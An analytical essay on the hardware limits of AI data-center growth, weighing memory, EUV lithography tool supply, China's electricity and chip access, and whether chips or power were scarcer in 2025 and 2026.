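AI chips can't easily use ordinary memory instead of high-bandwidth memory, because a chip has limited room along its edges for memory connections. In the space where one stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, ordinary memory delivers at most 0.13. With ordinary memory, the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

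Phone makers were the first to buy less memory. Patel says that Xiaomi and Oppo were cutting their cheaper models by half, and that worldwide phone sales might fall from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026. Memory prices were rising even as phone makers bought less, which makes those prices better evidence of AI demand.

Some cloud companies may have been stocking up for 2027 or buying early for fear of further price increases. Even so, a tripling in price is hard to reconcile with a general surplus of AI chips.

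### Lithography tools and the limit in 2030

Patel thinks the scarcest input by about 2030 will be a machine that only one company makes. An extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tool uses light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. ASML, in the Netherlands, sells each one for $300 million to $400 million. Patel works out how many of them a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires:

1. A gigawatt of data-center capacity takes about 55,000 wafers made with the 3-nanometer process, 6,000 made with the older 5-nanometer process, and 170,000 memory wafers.
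2. Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV tool about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and works 90 percent of the time, or roughly 590,000 passes a year.
4. Two million divided by 590,000 is 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5 tools.

Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV tools. ASML can make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade. That would bring the total to about 700 in 2030. If all of them were used for AI chips, they could make enough chips each year for 200 GW of data centers.

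Patel doubts that ASML could build tools much faster. Each tool contains about 18 extremely precise mirrors and lenses from Zeiss, which makes them in small numbers with specialized staff. ASML's suppliers also expect less growth in AI demand than AI companies do. The 3.5 tools cost about $1.2 billion, while Patel puts the cost of the gigawatt data center at $50 billion. Buyers could therefore pay far more for the tools, but they can't get many more of them by 2030.

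The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that tools will run out before electricity does. A capacity of 200 GW a year is nearly ten times the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add in 2026. Even a quarter of it, which Patel says would cover Sam Altman's goal of 52 GW a year, is more than three times the 15 GW a year of dependable new generation on American grids. Tools would become the limit only if the world first found ways to power data centers much faster. Patel believes it will, and his forecast about tools depends on that.

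Patel's estimate of tools per gigawatt could also be too high or too low. He leaves out future improvements in speed, which would reduce the number, but older tools process fewer than the 75 wafers an hour he assumes, which would increase it. A planned memory design that stacks cells vertically, perhaps arriving around the end of the decade, would need fewer EUV passes per gigabyte.

By Patel's own figures, EUV tools were not the main limit in 2026 either. Making twenty gigawatts of chips a year would occupy about 70 EUV tools, roughly a quarter of those already installed. In March he said the immediate problem was a lack of factory buildings to put tools in. In December Wei complained that toolmakers were delivering too slowly, which suggests either that TSMC's new buildings were ready sooner than Patel expected or that other kinds of tools had become scarce.

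### China has the power but not the chips

China's electricity supply has grown much faster than America's, but American export controls restrict its access to the best AI chips, and ASML sells no EUV tools there. Patel says that Chinese AI developers are adding computing capacity far more slowly than American ones, which suggests that electricity is not the main thing an AI industry needs.

Cheap power can make up for some of the gap. Huawei combines two dies in one package to get more from an older manufacturing process, and a country with spare electricity can tolerate chips that do less work per watt. But large models run on many chips at once, and more electricity doesn't fix the slow movement of data between them. Patel says Nvidia's Blackwell systems can run two Chinese models about 20 times as fast as its previous generation, although both generations use similar manufacturing processes.

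China's experience shows that abundant power doesn't help much without good chips. But it is weak evidence of which was scarcer in the United States, because China's chip shortage results largely from government policy.

### Who was short of chips, and when

The best explanation for late 2025 is that a few companies had enough chips while others were short of them. Microsoft had GPUs it couldn't plug in, while Google couldn't get enough TPUs. Chips were also hard to redistribute. Microsoft's spare GPUs couldn't serve a customer who needed TPUs, and other companies could use them only if they had a site with enough power.

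The evidence for 2026 better supports the view that power and chips were both short, at different sites. A cloud company can be waiting for transformers at some sites and GPUs at others. Patel said in March that all the Blackwell capacity Oracle and CoreWeave were about to open already had customers, and that construction delays were keeping them and several other cloud companies from delivering everything they had promised. Wei named both power and chips as constraints in June. Companies kept ordering generators while paying record prices for memory.

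Another possibility is that power caught up first. A data center can take less than a year to build (Patel says Amazon has finished some in eight months), whereas a chip factory takes two or three years. A shortage of buildings that companies noticed in 2025 could therefore ease during 2026, long before new chip factories opened. Microsoft's faster installation of GPUs and OpenAI's statement that its limit had moved from power to chips both fit this account.

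But demand also jumped in early 2026, which could have caused the same change without any improvement in power. Patel says Anthropic added about $6 billion of annualized revenue in February. A jump like that makes every input scarcer, and the worst shortage appears wherever supply is slowest to respond. The slowest input was probably chips, because the wafers were already allocated and no new memory factories were due before late 2027. Continuing delays at utilities suggest power hadn't fully caught up, even if it was no longer the tightest limit for some companies.

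The supplies of chips and power are also close enough in size that one late factory or a few delayed substations could change which was the limit. The interviewer in Patel's podcast used a round figure of 150,000 wafers a month for the 3-nanometer process. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, Nvidia's expected 70 percent share would be enough for about 23 GW of Rubin chips a year worldwide, not counting chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. SemiAnalysis expected American data centers alone to grow by 21 GW in 2026, while Goldman Sachs expected about 13.6 GW.
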